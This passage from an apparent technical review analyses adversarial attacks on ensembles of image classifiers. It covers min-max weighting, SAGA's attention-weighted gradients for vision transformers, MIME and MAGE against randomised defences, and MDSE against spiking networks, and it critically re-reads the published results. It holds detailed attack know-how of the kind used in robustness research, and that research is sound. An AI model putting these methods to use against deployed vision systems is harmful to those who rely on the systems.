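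3. It projects the result back onto the simplex by setting $w_m = \max(b_m - \mu,\, 0)$, with the number $\mu$ chosen so that the weights sum to one. A simple search by repeated halving finds $\mu$.

In the two-pixel example, the attack starts at (0.1, 0.1) with equal weights, $\beta = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. The first input step changes nothing. The margin losses are 1.05 for A and −0.05 for B, so the update gives 0.08 and 0.52. These sum to 0.6, so the projection adds 0.2 to each, making the weights 0.28 and 0.72. A's pull on the first pixel is still stronger ($0.28 \times 10$ against 0.72), so the picture does not change. The next two updates bring the weights to (0.104, 0.896) and then (0, 1). The following three input steps each lower the first pixel by 0.02, and the attack reaches (0.04, 0.1).

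The regulariser can also make the attack fail. If this example ran for longer, the first pixel would settle around $0.074\gamma$, where the weights and the losses balance. B is wrong there only if $\gamma$ is below about 0.67. If $\gamma$ is above about 1.34, the attack never leaves the corner. A suitable $\gamma$ therefore depends on the size of the losses. Wang and colleagues found that values around 4 worked best in an experiment on MNIST, but their losses could be as high as 50.

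Each iteration needs one gradient evaluation per member, the same as with equal weights. The weight update needs only the losses, which the next forward pass computes anyway. The paper also proves that the attack converges at a rate of $1/T$ after $T$ iterations if the step sizes are small enough and the losses' gradients don't change too abruptly. But it converges to a stationary point, where no small change improves the objective to first order, and the input at that point may still fail to fool one of the models. Networks made of linear pieces also violate the assumption about gradients, since their gradients jump where two pieces meet.

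The same alternation is possible without white-box access. In *Min-Max Optimization without Gradients*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2020) estimate the input gradient by querying the models at randomly shifted inputs.

### Results on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared their attack with PGD on the average loss, a method that had come fifth in a 2018 attack competition. They used four undefended networks for each dataset: a fully connected network (A), a network made only of convolutions (B), the small convolutional network LeNet (C) and an enlarged LeNet (D). Both attacks maximised the margin loss for 50 steps, or 200 gradient evaluations per picture. The l-infinity budget was 0.2 on MNIST and 0.05 on CIFAR-10. The first four rows give each model's accuracy after the attack:

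| | MNIST, equal weights | MNIST, min-max | CIFAR-10, equal weights | CIFAR-10, min-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.05% | 2.47% | 19.69% | 7.21% |
| B | 0.07% | 0.37% | 1.55% | 2.68% |
| C | 41.10% | 7.39% | 5.61% | 4.74% |
| D | 35.03% | 5.81% | 4.26% | 4.59% |
| All-member success | 48.17% | 90.16% | 73.29% | 84.36% |

On MNIST, the equal-weights attack fooled A and B on almost every picture, but C and D still classified more than a third of the pictures correctly. Min-max's success rate was 1.4 points lower on A and 0.3 lower on B, but 34 points higher on C and 29 higher on D. The weights changed as intended. D's weight rose to 0.45 because D was hard to fool at first, then fell to 0.3 once further effort on D brought little improvement.

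They repeated the comparison with three other norms and with a second set of CIFAR-10 models, in which three larger convolutional networks, VGG16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet, replaced B, C and D. Min-max fooled every model in the set more often in all twelve combinations, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The average improvements given in the paper, 40.79% on MNIST and 17.48% on CIFAR-10, are relative and correspond to gains of about 24 and 12 percentage points. The advantage was largest at moderate budgets.

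This is strong evidence that equal weights are a poor choice for fooling every model at once, but the CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence than they seem. In both sets, nearly all of the gain came from A, a weak classifier with a clean accuracy of only 55%. The larger networks' accuracy was close to zero under either attack. The success rates also seem to include pictures that a model got wrong before the attack. If so, an attacker who did nothing would succeed against A on 45% of the test set. For this task, the study did not test ImageNet pictures or adversarially trained target models.

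Min-max can also do worse on average success. Wang and colleagues used the same method to find one perturbation that works on several pictures at once, with a weight for each picture instead of each model. With groups of ten CIFAR-10 pictures and GoogLeNet as the target, min-max raised the share of groups in which every picture was misclassified from 0.4% to 2.4%, but lowered the share of individual pictures misclassified from 59.0% to 45.5%.

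### Could fixed weights do as well?

If all that matters is giving hard models more weight, an attacker could choose good weights once and keep them. The same paper tested several such schemes under the l-infinity budgets above:

| Weights | MNIST, all-member success | CIFAR-10, all-member success |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 48.17% | 73.29% |
| Equal, leaving out B | 53.39% | 56.89% |
| Equal, with each loss clipped at 40 | 71.54% | 77.82% |
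| Set by hand: 0.2, 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 | 74.34% | 73.45% |
| Mean final weights of the min-max attack | 77.84% | 81.04% |
| Min-max | 90.16% | 84.36% |

Dropping a model from the attack because it looks easy to fool is risky. On MNIST, model B kept 21.57% accuracy when the attack gave it no weight, compared with 0.07% when it had a quarter of the weight. The hand-set weights follow the order of difficulty on MNIST, where C was the hardest model to fool. On CIFAR-10, A was the hardest, so the same weights gave it too little if the researchers reused them.

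The weights in the fifth row came from the min-max attack itself, yet holding them fixed made the attack 12 points worse on MNIST and 3 points worse on CIFAR-10. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the weights have to change during the attack. The two-pixel example supports this view, because fixed weights fail there unless their ratio is exactly ten to one. But the fixed weights were also averages over many pictures, and the right balance probably differs from picture to picture. Giving each picture its own fixed weights would show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

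The third row suggests a simpler remedy, which is to clip the losses. The weights stay equal, but an easy model stops influencing the attack once its loss reaches the limit. Even with a limit of 40, which is very high for a margin between logits, clipping alone brought 23 of the 42 points that min-max gained on MNIST. Under the standard setting in these experiments, a fooled model kept influencing the attack until its wrong class led by 50, which made the equal-weights attack weaker than necessary.

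In *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, Perdomo and Singer (2019) set the limit at zero, so a model contributes nothing as soon as it is wrong. Equal weights are then enough in the two-pixel example, because A drops out of the sum at (0.1, 0.1) and the attack follows B's gradient to (0.04, 0.1). For linear classifiers with two classes, Perdomo and Singer prove that PGD on this sum can get arbitrarily close to the optimum if some change within the budget fools every model. No such guarantee exists for neural networks, but testing min-max against equal weights with a limit near zero would still be much more demanding than the test in the table.

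### When no single change is enough

Sometimes no change within the budget fools every model. For linear models, the attacker could in principle check this by searching the inputs that produce each combination of answers. The inputs for any one combination form a convex region, which is easy to search, but $n$ models with $k$ classes have $k^n$ possible combinations. With ten classes and five models, that is 100,000. Perdomo and Singer show that the problem is NP-hard in general when the number of models can grow, so probably no efficient method solves every case.

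They suggest that the attacker should then randomise. Suppose the attacker in the two-pixel example can use only the corners of the square. Any single corner leaves at least one model always right. If the attacker draws (0.1, 0.1) or (−0.1, 0.1) with equal odds, each model is wrong half the time, so knowing the odds doesn't help the defender choose a better model.

This is a zero-sum game in which the defender picks probabilities for the models and the attacker picks probabilities for the changes. To solve it approximately, Perdomo and Singer start with equal probabilities for the models and attack the set of models weighted by those probabilities. They then multiply the probability of each fooled model by a number below one, rescale, and attack again. The final attack draws at random from all the changes found. Unlike min-max, this method runs a whole attack between weight updates. It also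 has a different goal. In the example with corners, all-member success stays at zero because no single picture fools both models.

### Directions that harm every member

Whether a small step can lower every model's confidence in the true class depends on the angles between the models' gradients. Adam and Speciel (2020), in *Evaluating Ensemble Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks*, treat each model as approximately linear near the picture, so half of all directions lower a given model's confidence. The directions that lower it for every model form a cone where these half-spaces overlap. If the cone is empty, every small step leaves at least one model's confidence unchanged or raises it.

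For two models whose gradients form an angle $\theta$, the cone contains a share of all directions equal to

$$\frac{\pi - \theta}{2\pi}$$

This share is 50% for identical gradients, 25% for perpendicular ones and zero for opposite ones. In the two-pixel example, the angle is about 97 degrees and the share is 23%. Independently trained models tend to have nearly perpendicular gradients, so Adam and Speciel expect a share of about $1/2^n$ for $n$ models, or roughly 0.1% for ten.

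An attacker doesn't pick directions at random, so can find one that harms all the models even if only a small share of directions do. Such a direction always exists if the gradients are linearly independent, which is very likely for a few models and thousands of pixel values. But with $n$ perpendicular gradients of equal length, the best common direction under an l2 budget harms each model only $1/\sqrt{n}$ times as fast as an attack on that model alone. For four models, the attacker would need about twice the budget.

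The size of the cone also doesn't measure how much the attacker has to change the input. Adam and Speciel point out that three copies of one adversarially trained model have a share of 50%, the highest possible, but could still be harder to fool than three ordinary models with a share of 12.5%.

*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) uses a known method to find a direction inside the cone. It starts from the weights that make the combined gradient $\sum_m w_m \nabla_x L_m$ as short as possible. A small step along this gradient raises every member's loss, unless its length is zero, in which case the cone is empty. In the two-pixel example, the weights are 0.115 for A and 0.885 for B, and the direction is (0.26, 2.89), which raises both losses equally fast. Moving in a straight line from the clean picture in this direction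 leads to about (0.009, 0.1), which fools both models.

Under an l-infinity budget, however, the attack keeps only the sign of each entry, here (+, +). That step raises A's loss six times as fast as B's and leads back to the corner where B is not fooled. With other gradients, such as (2.2, 0.79) for A and (−2, 1.21) for B, taking the sign turns a direction that raises both losses into one that lowers B's.

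This method aims for a Pareto-optimal point, where no permitted change raises one loss without lowering another. Such a point need not fool every model. In the example, the whole top edge of the square is Pareto-optimal, but only about a quarter of it fools both models. Bui and colleagues also found that one model tends to dominate the search. A possible reason is that when the gradients are perpendicular, the formula makes each model's weight inversely proportional to the squared length of its gradient. A model with a very small gradient then gets almost all the weight, even if it is already wrong.

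Their remedy is to add a penalty on the weights of models that the current picture already fools. With $F$ for the set of those models and $u$ for the number of the others, the penalty is

$$\lambda \left( \sum_{m \in F} w_m^2 + \frac{1}{u}\Big(\sum_{m \in F} w_m\Big)^2 \right)$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. At (0.1, 0.1) only A is wrong, and any $\lambda$ above 16 lowers A's weight enough for the attack to leave the corner and move towards the changes that fool both. As with $\gamma$ in the min-max attack, the necessary strength depends on scale, in this case on the squared size of the gradients.

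Bui and colleagues tested their attack on sets of models drawn from six network architectures, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and took all-member success as the main measure. They trained the target models adversarially because attacks on ordinary networks were already close to the maximum success rate. They report that their attack beat earlier ones by a wide margin.

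## How does SAGA attack transformers and convolutional networks together?

Equal weights work especially badly when the models in an ensemble have gradients of very different sizes, as a vision transformer and a large convolutional network can. Mahmood and colleagues designed the Self-Attention Gradient Attack (SAGA) for such pairs in 2021. They wanted to attack both models at once because images crafted to fool one kind of model often failed to fool the other.

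### Transfer between the two kinds

Their evidence was a table of transfer rates between every pair of eight CIFAR-10 models. Four were transformers (one of them the hybrid ViT-R50), two were Big Transfer (BiT) models and two were ordinary ResNets. BiT models are convolutional networks that, like these transformers, learn first from a very large collection of images and then from the smaller dataset on which they are tested. For each pair, the researchers took 1,000 pictures that both models classified correctly, ran FGSM, PGD and MIM on one model, and recorded the highest misclassification rate that any of the three attacks achieved on the other. These are some of the rates:

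| Crafted on | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | BiT-R50x1 | BiT-R101x3 | ResNet-164 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B-16 | 99.6% (copy) | 88.9% | 43.4% | 45.0% | 14.0% |
| ViT-L-16 | 78.4% | 89.6% (copy) | 42.5% | 44.7% | 14.8% |
| BiT-R50x1 | 10.9% | 5.7% | 100.0% (copy) | 51.4% | 9.0% |
| BiT-R101x3 | 20.3% | 13.7% | 75.9% | 100.0% (copy) | 9.3% |
| ResNet-164 | 8.1% | 5.0% | 22.3% | 11.2% | 85.7% (copy) |

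"Copy" means that the researchers trained the same architecture a second time and crafted the images on that second model. Transfer between copies was at least 85.7%, so separate training doesn't explain the low transfer rates elsewhere in the table.

Mahmood and colleagues call the transfer between transformers and BiT models extremely low, but on CIFAR-10 this is true in only one direction. Images crafted on a BiT model fooled the four transformers 4.5% to 20.3% of the time, while images crafted on a transformer fooled the BiT models 42.5% to 62.0% of the time. (One sentence in the paper swaps the table's rows and columns, but the caption and the examples in the discussion agree with this reading.) On ImageNet, the rates were 7.6% to 13.5% from BiT models to transformers and 26.3% to 40.8% from transformers to BiT models.

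The kind of model also doesn't fully explain transfer rates. Adversarial examples transferred between the two ImageNet BiT models only 24.9% and 28.0% of the time in the two directions. Between two ViT-L-16 models with different input sizes (224 and 512 pixels), the rates were 64.5% and 43.4%. Transfer also depends on the attack. On CIFAR-10, examples made with MIM transferred from ViT-L-16 to BiT-R101x3 44.7% of the time, while those made with PGD transferred only 18.3% of the time.

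Two models can have many weaknesses in common even when attacks transfer poorly between them. An attack computed only on the transformer may miss pictures that also fool the convolutional network, even if there are many of them within the budget. SAGA searches directly for pictures that fool both.

### The blended gradient

SAGA starts from the clean picture and repeats a sign step of size $\epsilon_s$:

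$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \epsilon_s \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(G(x_t)\big)$$

The direction $G$ blends the gradients of a set $K$ of convolutional networks and a set $V$ of vision transformers:

$$G = \sum_{k \in K} \alpha_k \nabla_x L_k + \sum_{v \in V} \alpha_v\, \phi_v \odot \nabla_x L_v$$

The attacker chooses each weight $\alpha$ before the attack and uses the same value for every picture and step. The symbol $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The attention map $\phi_v$ has one entry for each value in the picture, so it scales the transformer's gradient by a different amount at each pixel.

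With a single convolutional network and no transformer, SAGA is PGD without a random start. The printed update has no projection, and the attack doesn't need one if SAGA used the number and size of steps that the paper lists for PGD, because those steps add up to exactly the budget. Each step takes only one gradient evaluation per model, because the transformer's forward pass already computes the attention weights that SAGA uses to build its attention map.

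### How attention rollout builds the map

A vision transformer turns each image patch into a vector called a token. It usually adds a class token, which it uses at the end to classify the image. In each attention layer, every token receives a weighted mix of all the tokens, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The layer has several attention heads, which each compute their own mix in parallel. A skip connection then adds the token's old value to the result.

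After a few layers, every token contains information from many patches, so the weights in the last layer alone don't show which parts of the picture the class token depends on. Attention rollout estimates this by following the weights back through the layers. For layer $l$ with $n_h$ heads and attention matrices $W_{l,i}$, it computes

$$A_l = \frac{1}{n_h}\sum_{i=1}^{n_h}\big(0.5\,W_{l,i} + 0.5\,I\big)$$

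where the identity matrix $I$ stands for the skip connection. It then multiplies the matrices of all the layers.

Suppose a transformer has two layers, two heads in each, a class token and two patches, P and Q. In the second layer, the class token's weights on itself, P and Q are (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) in one head and (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) in the other. Their average is (0.2, 0.5, 0.3), and averaging that with (1, 0, 0) for the skip connection gives (0.6, 0.25, 0.15). Suppose the same calculation for the first layer gives

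$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0.7 & 0.2 & 0.1 \\ 0.1 & 0.6 & 0.3 \\ 0.1 & 0.1 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

with one row each for the class token, P and Q. Multiplying (0.6, 0.25, 0.15) by this matrix gives (0.46, 0.285, 0.255). The second layer alone put much more weight on P than on Q, but the rollout gives them nearly equal weight, because P had itself taken in a good deal of Q in the first layer.

The formula above averages the heads, as the text of the SAGA paper describes, but the paper's printed formula sums them. In the example, summing would double each layer's matrix and make the map four times as large. With 24 layers of 16 heads, the map would be $16^{24}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, times as large. This factor would overwhelm the weights $\alpha$, and the convolutional network would have almost no effect on the attack. The results below show the opposite when the weights are equal, so the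 experiments almost certainly used the average.

The printed formula omits another step. The product of the matrices has a row and a column for every token, but SAGA needs one number per pixel. The usual method is to take the class token's row and assign each patch's number to every pixel in that patch. SAGA then multiplies each pixel's number by the pixel's value in the picture. A pixel with the value 0.2 in P gets $0.285 \times 0.2 = 0.057$, and a pixel with the value 0.8 in Q gets $0.255 \times 0.8 = 0.204$.

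### What the map can change

The map's entries are never negative, because attention weights and pixel values aren't. When SAGA attacks one transformer alone, the map can therefore change the sizes of the gradient entries but can't reverse their signs, and the attack uses only the signs. The map affects the step only where a pixel value is exactly 0, because the map is also zero there and the attack leaves that pixel unchanged.

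When there is a second model, the map can determine whether the attack raises or lowers a pixel. Suppose that at both pixels in the example the transformer's gradient is 1, the convolutional network's is −0.1, and the two weights are equal. Without the map, the combined gradient is positive at both pixels, so the attack raises them. With the map, the transformer's gradient shrinks to 0.057 at the first pixel and 0.204 at the second. The attack now lowers the first pixel, where the convolutional network's gradient is larger in magnitude, and still raises the second. Changing the transformer's weight instead would have changed the balance at both pixels.

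One possible reason to use the map, then, is that the attacker can fool the convolutional network by changing patches that get little of the transformer's attention. But the transformer's gradient is already small at pixels that have little influence on its loss, so the attack may not need attention as a second measure of the same thing. Multiplying by the picture is harder to justify. In the example, the two patches get nearly equal attention, and the direction differs mostly because one pixel is brighter. On a black background, only the convolutional network affects the direction.

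Without the map, $G$ is the gradient of a weighted sum of losses, so a small enough sign step raises that sum unless the gradient is zero. The map scales the transformer's gradient differently at every pixel, so this increase is no longer guaranteed.

### What the experiments found

Mahmood and colleagues tested SAGA on 1,000 correctly classified pictures per dataset. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they attacked an ensemble of ViT-L-16 and BiT-R101x3 with an l-infinity budget of 0.031. For ImageNet, they attacked the 512-pixel ViT-L-16 and BiT-R152x4 with a budget of 0.062. They report attack success rates of 74.0% on CIFAR-10, 84.4% on CIFAR-100 and 91.8% on ImageNet. Each rate is an average over the two models, not the share of pictures that fooled both.

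The supplement gives the weights and the results for each model. The last column below is calculated from those results. If 72.7% of pictures fool one model and 75.3% fool the other, then between 48.0% and 72.7% fool both.

| Test set | Weights (transformer, BiT) | Transformer fooled | BiT fooled | Average | All-member success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5, 0.5 | 5.1% | 99.9% | 52.5% | 5.0–5.1% |
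| CIFAR-10 | 0.9998, 0.0002 | 72.7% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 48.0–72.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.5, 0.5 | 96.3% | 51.1% | 73.7% | 47.4–51.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.9985, 0.0015 | 83.3% | 85.5% | 84.4% | 68.8–83.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.5, 0.5 | 43.3% | 99.8% | 71.5% | 43.1–43.3% |
| ImageNet | 0.99, 0.01 | 86.7% | 88.0% | 87.3% | 74.7–86.7% |

With equal weights on CIFAR-10, the attack followed the BiT model's gradient almost everywhere and had almost no effect on the transformer. To balance the two models, the researchers had to give the transformer 5,000 times as much weight. This raised the average success rate by about 21 points, but it raised all-member success more, from about 5% to at least 48%.

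The BiT model's weight matters even though it is only 0.0002. With this weight, SAGA fooled the BiT model 75.3% of the time, compared with 44.7% for an attack on the transformer alone.

Two of the printed results are doubtful. For ImageNet, the main text gives 91.8%, but the supplement implies 87.3%. On CIFAR-100, giving the transformer more weight made it harder to fool and the BiT model easier, the reverse of what should happen. Perhaps the two models' figures were swapped in the equal-weights row. That wouldn't change the average or the range for all-member success.

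The best weights depend on the pair of models. When the researchers replaced the BiT model with ResNet-164 on CIFAR-10, the attack with equal weights fooled the transformer on 92.7% of pictures and the ResNet on only 61.7%. This time the convolutional network needed more weight. With a weight of 0.01 on the transformer and 0.99 on the ResNet, the attack fooled each model on about 85% of pictures. The supplement lists the chosen weights but doesn't describe how the researchers searched for them.

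The paper compared SAGA with two baselines. "Single MIM" was the MIM attack on whichever of the two models gave the better result against the ensemble. "Basic" combined the two models' gradients without weights. SAGA beat both on all three datasets, but the paper shows the baselines' results only as bars in a chart. We can roughly estimate single MIM's results from the paper's tables. On CIFAR-10, MIM fooled ViT-L-16 on 94.1% of pictures and transferred to BiT-R101x3 on 44.7%, for an average of 69.4%, less than five points behind SAGA. The same calculation gives 72.7% on CIFAR-100 and 63.2% on ImageNet, where SAGA's lead was much larger. These estimates combine runs that may have used different pictures and numbers of steps, so they could be a few points off.

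None of these comparisons isolates the attention map, so the evidence for SAGA so far supports only its unequal weights. The rows in the table differ only in their weights. The description of the basic attack doesn't make clear whether it kept the map. If it did, the comparison with SAGA tests only the weights. If it didn't, the comparison changes both the weights and the map. To find out what the map contributes, someone would have to run SAGA with every entry of the map set to one and then retune the weights. Retuning is necessary because removing the map changes the size of the transformer's gradient, and weights tuned for the old size would be wrong.

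### Auto-SAGA and weights that adjust themselves

In *Securing the Spike*, an early version of their work on spiking networks, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) introduced Auto-SAGA, which adjusts SAGA's weights during the attack. They had found that attacks transferred even less between spiking networks and transformers. On CIFAR-10, one spiking ResNet misclassified only 8.1% of the adversarial images crafted on ViT-L-16, and ViT-L-16 misclassified 4.8% of those crafted on the spiking network.

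They later developed the method into an attack called Mixed Dynamic Spiking Estimation (MDSE), for which they give the weight update in full. With $z$ for a model's logits and $y$ for the true class, it uses

$$F = \max\Big(z_y - \max_{j \ne y} z_j,\; 0\Big), \qquad \alpha_m \leftarrow \alpha_m - r\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha_m}$$

$F$ is the true class's lead while the model is right, and zero once it is wrong. The learning rate $r$ sets how fast the weights change. The update depends on how a slightly different weight would have changed the last step, and whether that would have reduced the lead.

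The weight affects the picture only through the sign function, whose derivative is zero wherever it exists. Xu and colleagues therefore replace it with the derivative of a smooth curve, much as an attacker on a spiking network replaces the derivative of a spike:

$$\frac{\partial x}{\partial \alpha_m} \approx \sigma\,\epsilon_s\,\mathrm{sech}^2(\sigma S) \odot \nabla_x L_m$$

Here $S$ is the sum of the models' gradients and $\sigma$ sets how sharp the curve is. (By the chain rule, $S$ should include the weights, but the printed formula omits them.) The factor $\mathrm{sech}^2(\sigma S)$ is 1 where the gradients cancel and 0.07 where $\sigma S$ is 2. The weights therefore change most at pixels where the models' gradients have opposite signs and similar sizes, and where a small change in their balance could reverse the step.

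Each pixel value in the image has its own weight for each model, because the attack doesn't sum these derivatives over the image. The weights can therefore do what the attention map does in SAGA, but they change in response to the attack's progress.

Suppose model A's gradient at one pixel is 3, model B's is −1, and both weights are 1. The blended gradient is 2, so the attack raises the pixel, which helps the attack on A but hurts the attack on B. Once A misclassifies the image, its $F$ is zero and its weight stops changing. B still classifies the image correctly, so its weight at this pixel grows, and once that weight exceeds 3, the attack starts to lower the pixel.

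This assumes that the attack computes $F$ from each model's own logits, which the formula does not specify. If the attack also maximises the margin loss, a weight can never fall. While a model is right, its margin loss is $-F$, so raising its weight never increases $F$ to first order. The balance between models shifts only because the weights of those that are still right keep growing. In the min-max attack, by contrast, the weights sum to one.

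### MIME and MAGE for defences that use randomness

Rathbun and colleagues studied two defences that change the picture at random before classifying it. Barrage of Random Transforms (BaRT) applies several image transformations in random order with random settings. Trash is Treasure first attacks one network, then gives the altered picture to a second network trained on such pictures.

A single gradient can point in the wrong direction when a defence transforms its input at random. Suppose a pixel's gradient is 5 under one transformation and −1 under each of two others, all equally likely. The average is 1, so raising the pixel increases the expected loss, but an attacker who samples only one transformation will lower the pixel two times out of three.

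Their remedy for a single defence is the Momentum Iterative Method over Expectation (MIME). It averages the gradient over random transformations $t$ and adds momentum with a decay factor $\gamma$:

$$g_i = \gamma\, g_{i-1} + \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\nabla_{t(x)} L\big]$$

In practice the attacker estimates the average from a sample, so each step needs one gradient evaluation per sampled transformation. The formula takes the gradient with respect to the transformed picture $t(x)$, not the original one, so the attack works even if a transformation has no derivative. But the attack then applies this gradient to the original pixels as if the transformation had not moved them, which may be inaccurate when it has.

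These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031. The number after BaRT refers to how many transformations it uses, and the brackets give the networks in each version of Trash is Treasure:

| Defence | Clean accuracy | Better of MIM and Auto-PGD | MIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaRT-1 | 98.4% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| BaRT-5 | 95.3% | 39.5% | 15.0% |
| BaRT-10 | 92.5% | 59.5% | 43.5% |
| Trash is Treasure (BiT, ViT) | 90.1% | 52.0% | 8.6% |
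| Trash is Treasure (VGG, ResNet) | 76.6% | 40.7% | 26.2% |

MIME was much stronger on every defence except BaRT-1, which already had little robustness. Averaging helped, though part of the gain may come from extra computation.

Attacks tailored to one defence seldom worked on another. Only 0.8% of the pictures crafted against BaRT-1 fooled a vision transformer with friendly adversarial training, and the average transfer rate between defences was 21.6%. Rathbun and colleagues therefore combined MIME with Auto-SAGA to attack several defences at once. In their Multi-Agent Gradient Expectation attack (MAGE), the blended gradient becomes

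$$G_i = \gamma\, G_{i-1} + \sum_{k \in D \setminus R} \alpha_k\, \phi_k \odot \nabla_x L_k + \sum_{r \in R} \alpha_r\, \phi_r \odot \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_{t(x)} L_r\big]$$

where $D$ is the set of all the defences and $R$ the set of those that use randomness. The attack then takes the same sign step as SAGA. It also takes the weights from Auto-SAGA and the attention map from SAGA, with every entry of the map set to one for models that aren't vision transformers. A variant, MAGE-D, targets ensembles that reject a picture when their members disagree.

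### MDSE and the choice of gradient

An attacker on a spiking network has to choose a surrogate gradient, and no choice works best everywhere. MDSE chooses again at every step. For each spiking network it computes a gradient with every function $u$ in a set $U$, tries the resulting step, and keeps the function that leads to the highest loss:

$$u_i = \arg\max_{u \in U} L\big(x_i + \text{step}(u)\big)$$

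It then combines the chosen gradients with those of the other models, using the self-adjusting weights. With seven functions, each step needs seven backward passes through a spiking network, so 40 steps need 280, compared with 40 for PGD on the same network. The weight update needs further backward passes, because it uses the gradient of $F$, which isn't the gradient of the loss that the attack maximises.

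Xu and colleagues attacked 13 pairs of undefended models on CIFAR-10, 13 on CIFAR-100 and seven on ImageNet. Each pair contained at least one spiking network. They used the same budgets as in the SAGA experiments and ran each attack for 40 steps on 1,000 correctly classified pictures. They counted a picture as a success only if it fooled both models.

MDSE used two kinds of baseline. For the first, it ran MIM, PGD and Auto-PGD on each model of a pair separately and kept the better result for each attack. The second was SAGA with both weights fixed at 0.5, a setting that had already performed badly in the original SAGA experiments.

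| Test set | Pair | Best single-model attack | SAGA, equal weights | MDSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L-16, spiking VGG-16 | 10.7% | 52.4% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L-16, spiking ResNet | 12.5% | 23.9% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | BiT-R101x3, spiking VGG-16 | 15.3% | 31.6% | 95.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16, spiking VGG-16 built from a trained VGG-16 | 90.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L-16, spiking ResNet | 28.3% | 74.5% | 78.9% |
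| ImageNet | ViT-L-16, spiking ResNet | 66.1% | 73.7% | 97.3% |

On average, MDSE succeeded on 93.8% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 47.3% for SAGA. The averages were 86.2% and 61.8% on CIFAR-100, and 99.4% and 90.3% on ImageNet. In the fourth row, attacking several models had no advantage. The spiking network started from the weights of an ordinary trained network and kept its weaknesses, so pictures crafted on one model usually fooled the other.

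The paper concludes that MDSE "improves attack effectiveness by 91.4%" over Auto-PGD on pairs of a spiking network and a transformer. That figure matches the first row, where Auto-PGD fooled both models on 6.4% of pictures and MDSE on 97.8%, a difference of 91.4 percentage points. This is the largest such gap among the 13 CIFAR-10 pairs, not an average, and Auto-PGD used only one of the two models. On the same pair, MIM fooled both models on 10.7% of pictures and SAGA with equal weights on 52.4%.

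A more demanding comparison, on a single pair, gave MDSE a far smaller lead. The rival was a multi-model version of the attack from *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, which combines momentum with random changes to the input and uses fixed weights. The pair was an ordinary VGG-16 and a spiking ResNet-18:

| Test set, steps and budget | SAGA, equal weights | Input diversity, both models | MDSE |
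|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 19 steps, 0.031 | 31.9% | 82.8% | 88.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 40 steps, 0.031 | 26.6% | 86.6% | 90.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 19 steps, 0.059 | 60.4% | 92.1% | 99.0% |
| ImageNet, 19 steps, 0.031 | 69.8% | 99.4% | 99.7% |

MDSE led by 0.3 to 6.9 points. An attack with fixed weights thus achieved most of the improvement over SAGA, so self-adjusting weights can't be the only way to fool this pair. The pair contains no vision transformer, so SAGA had no attention map and added the two gradients with equal weights.

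### Adjusted weights or better gradients?

MDSE changes both the weights and the choice of surrogate gradient. On pairs of adversarially trained spiking networks, Xu and colleagues also ran it with a single surrogate gradient, which isolates the second change. These are the all-member success rates on CIFAR-10, with the same names for the training methods as before:

| Pair | Best single-model attack | SAGA, equal weights | Adjusted weights, one surrogate gradient | Full MDSE |
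|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIC, HIRE | 57.8% | 38.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| Friendly, HIRE | 11.6% | 12.0% | 22.6% | 47.1% |
| Generated pictures, HIRE | 8.5% | 13.8% | 21.4% | 38.5% |
| Generated pictures, friendly | 22.2% | 21.2% | 23.2% | 29.7% |
| Friendly, TIC | 10.3% | 8.4% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Generated pictures, TIC | 8.6% | 7.1% | 22.2% | 25.4% |

In the pairs that include a TIC network, most of the gain over SAGA came with the adjusted weights. Equal weights did worse on these pairs than the best single-model attack. In the other three pairs, the extra surrogate gradients helped more, by as much as 24.5 points for friendly training and HIRE.

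MDSE may have made that large gain mainly because its set included a better surrogate gradient than the single one, which was apparently arctan. On CIFAR-10, PGD fooled the HIRE network on 96.4% of pictures with the surrogate gradient from the network's training method, about 30 points more than with arctan. An attacker who used the training method's surrogate gradient at every step might have done as well as MDSE. On CIFAR-100, extra surrogate gradients added only 1.0 to 6.4 points.

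More functions don't always help. On the pair trained with generated pictures and friendly training, MDSE succeeded on 23.2% of pictures with one function, 28.4% with four, 27.6% with five and 29.7% with seven. Adding functions can't lower the best loss among the trial steps at a given point, but the step with the best immediate loss may lead to a worse result later.

Even the full attack fooled both networks of the last pair on only 25.4% of pictures, although Auto-PGD had fooled each network separately on more than half. Perhaps few changes within the budget fool both networks, or perhaps MDSE fails to find the ones that do.

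## Why do standard attacks overrate some ensembles, and what breaks them?

Three small CIFAR-10 networks trained with a defence called ADP show how hard it can be to tell whether an ensemble is robust or the attack on it is weak. In 2022 Yu and colleagues combined the same three networks under three rules and compared these robust accuracies, all with an l-infinity budget of 0.01:

| Rule | Defence's own evaluation | PGD with momentum | Longest version of MORA |
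|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged probabilities | 29.12% | 5.98% | 0.34% |
| Majority vote | 41.62% | 9.32% | 0.29% |
| Averaged logits | 3.44% | 0.87% | 0.21% |

In the first column, the vote looks twelve times as robust as the averaged logits. In the last column, the ensemble has almost no robustness under any rule. Adversarial examples existed within the budget, but the gradient did not lead the attack to them, a problem known as gradient masking.

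### How an ensemble can mislead the gradient

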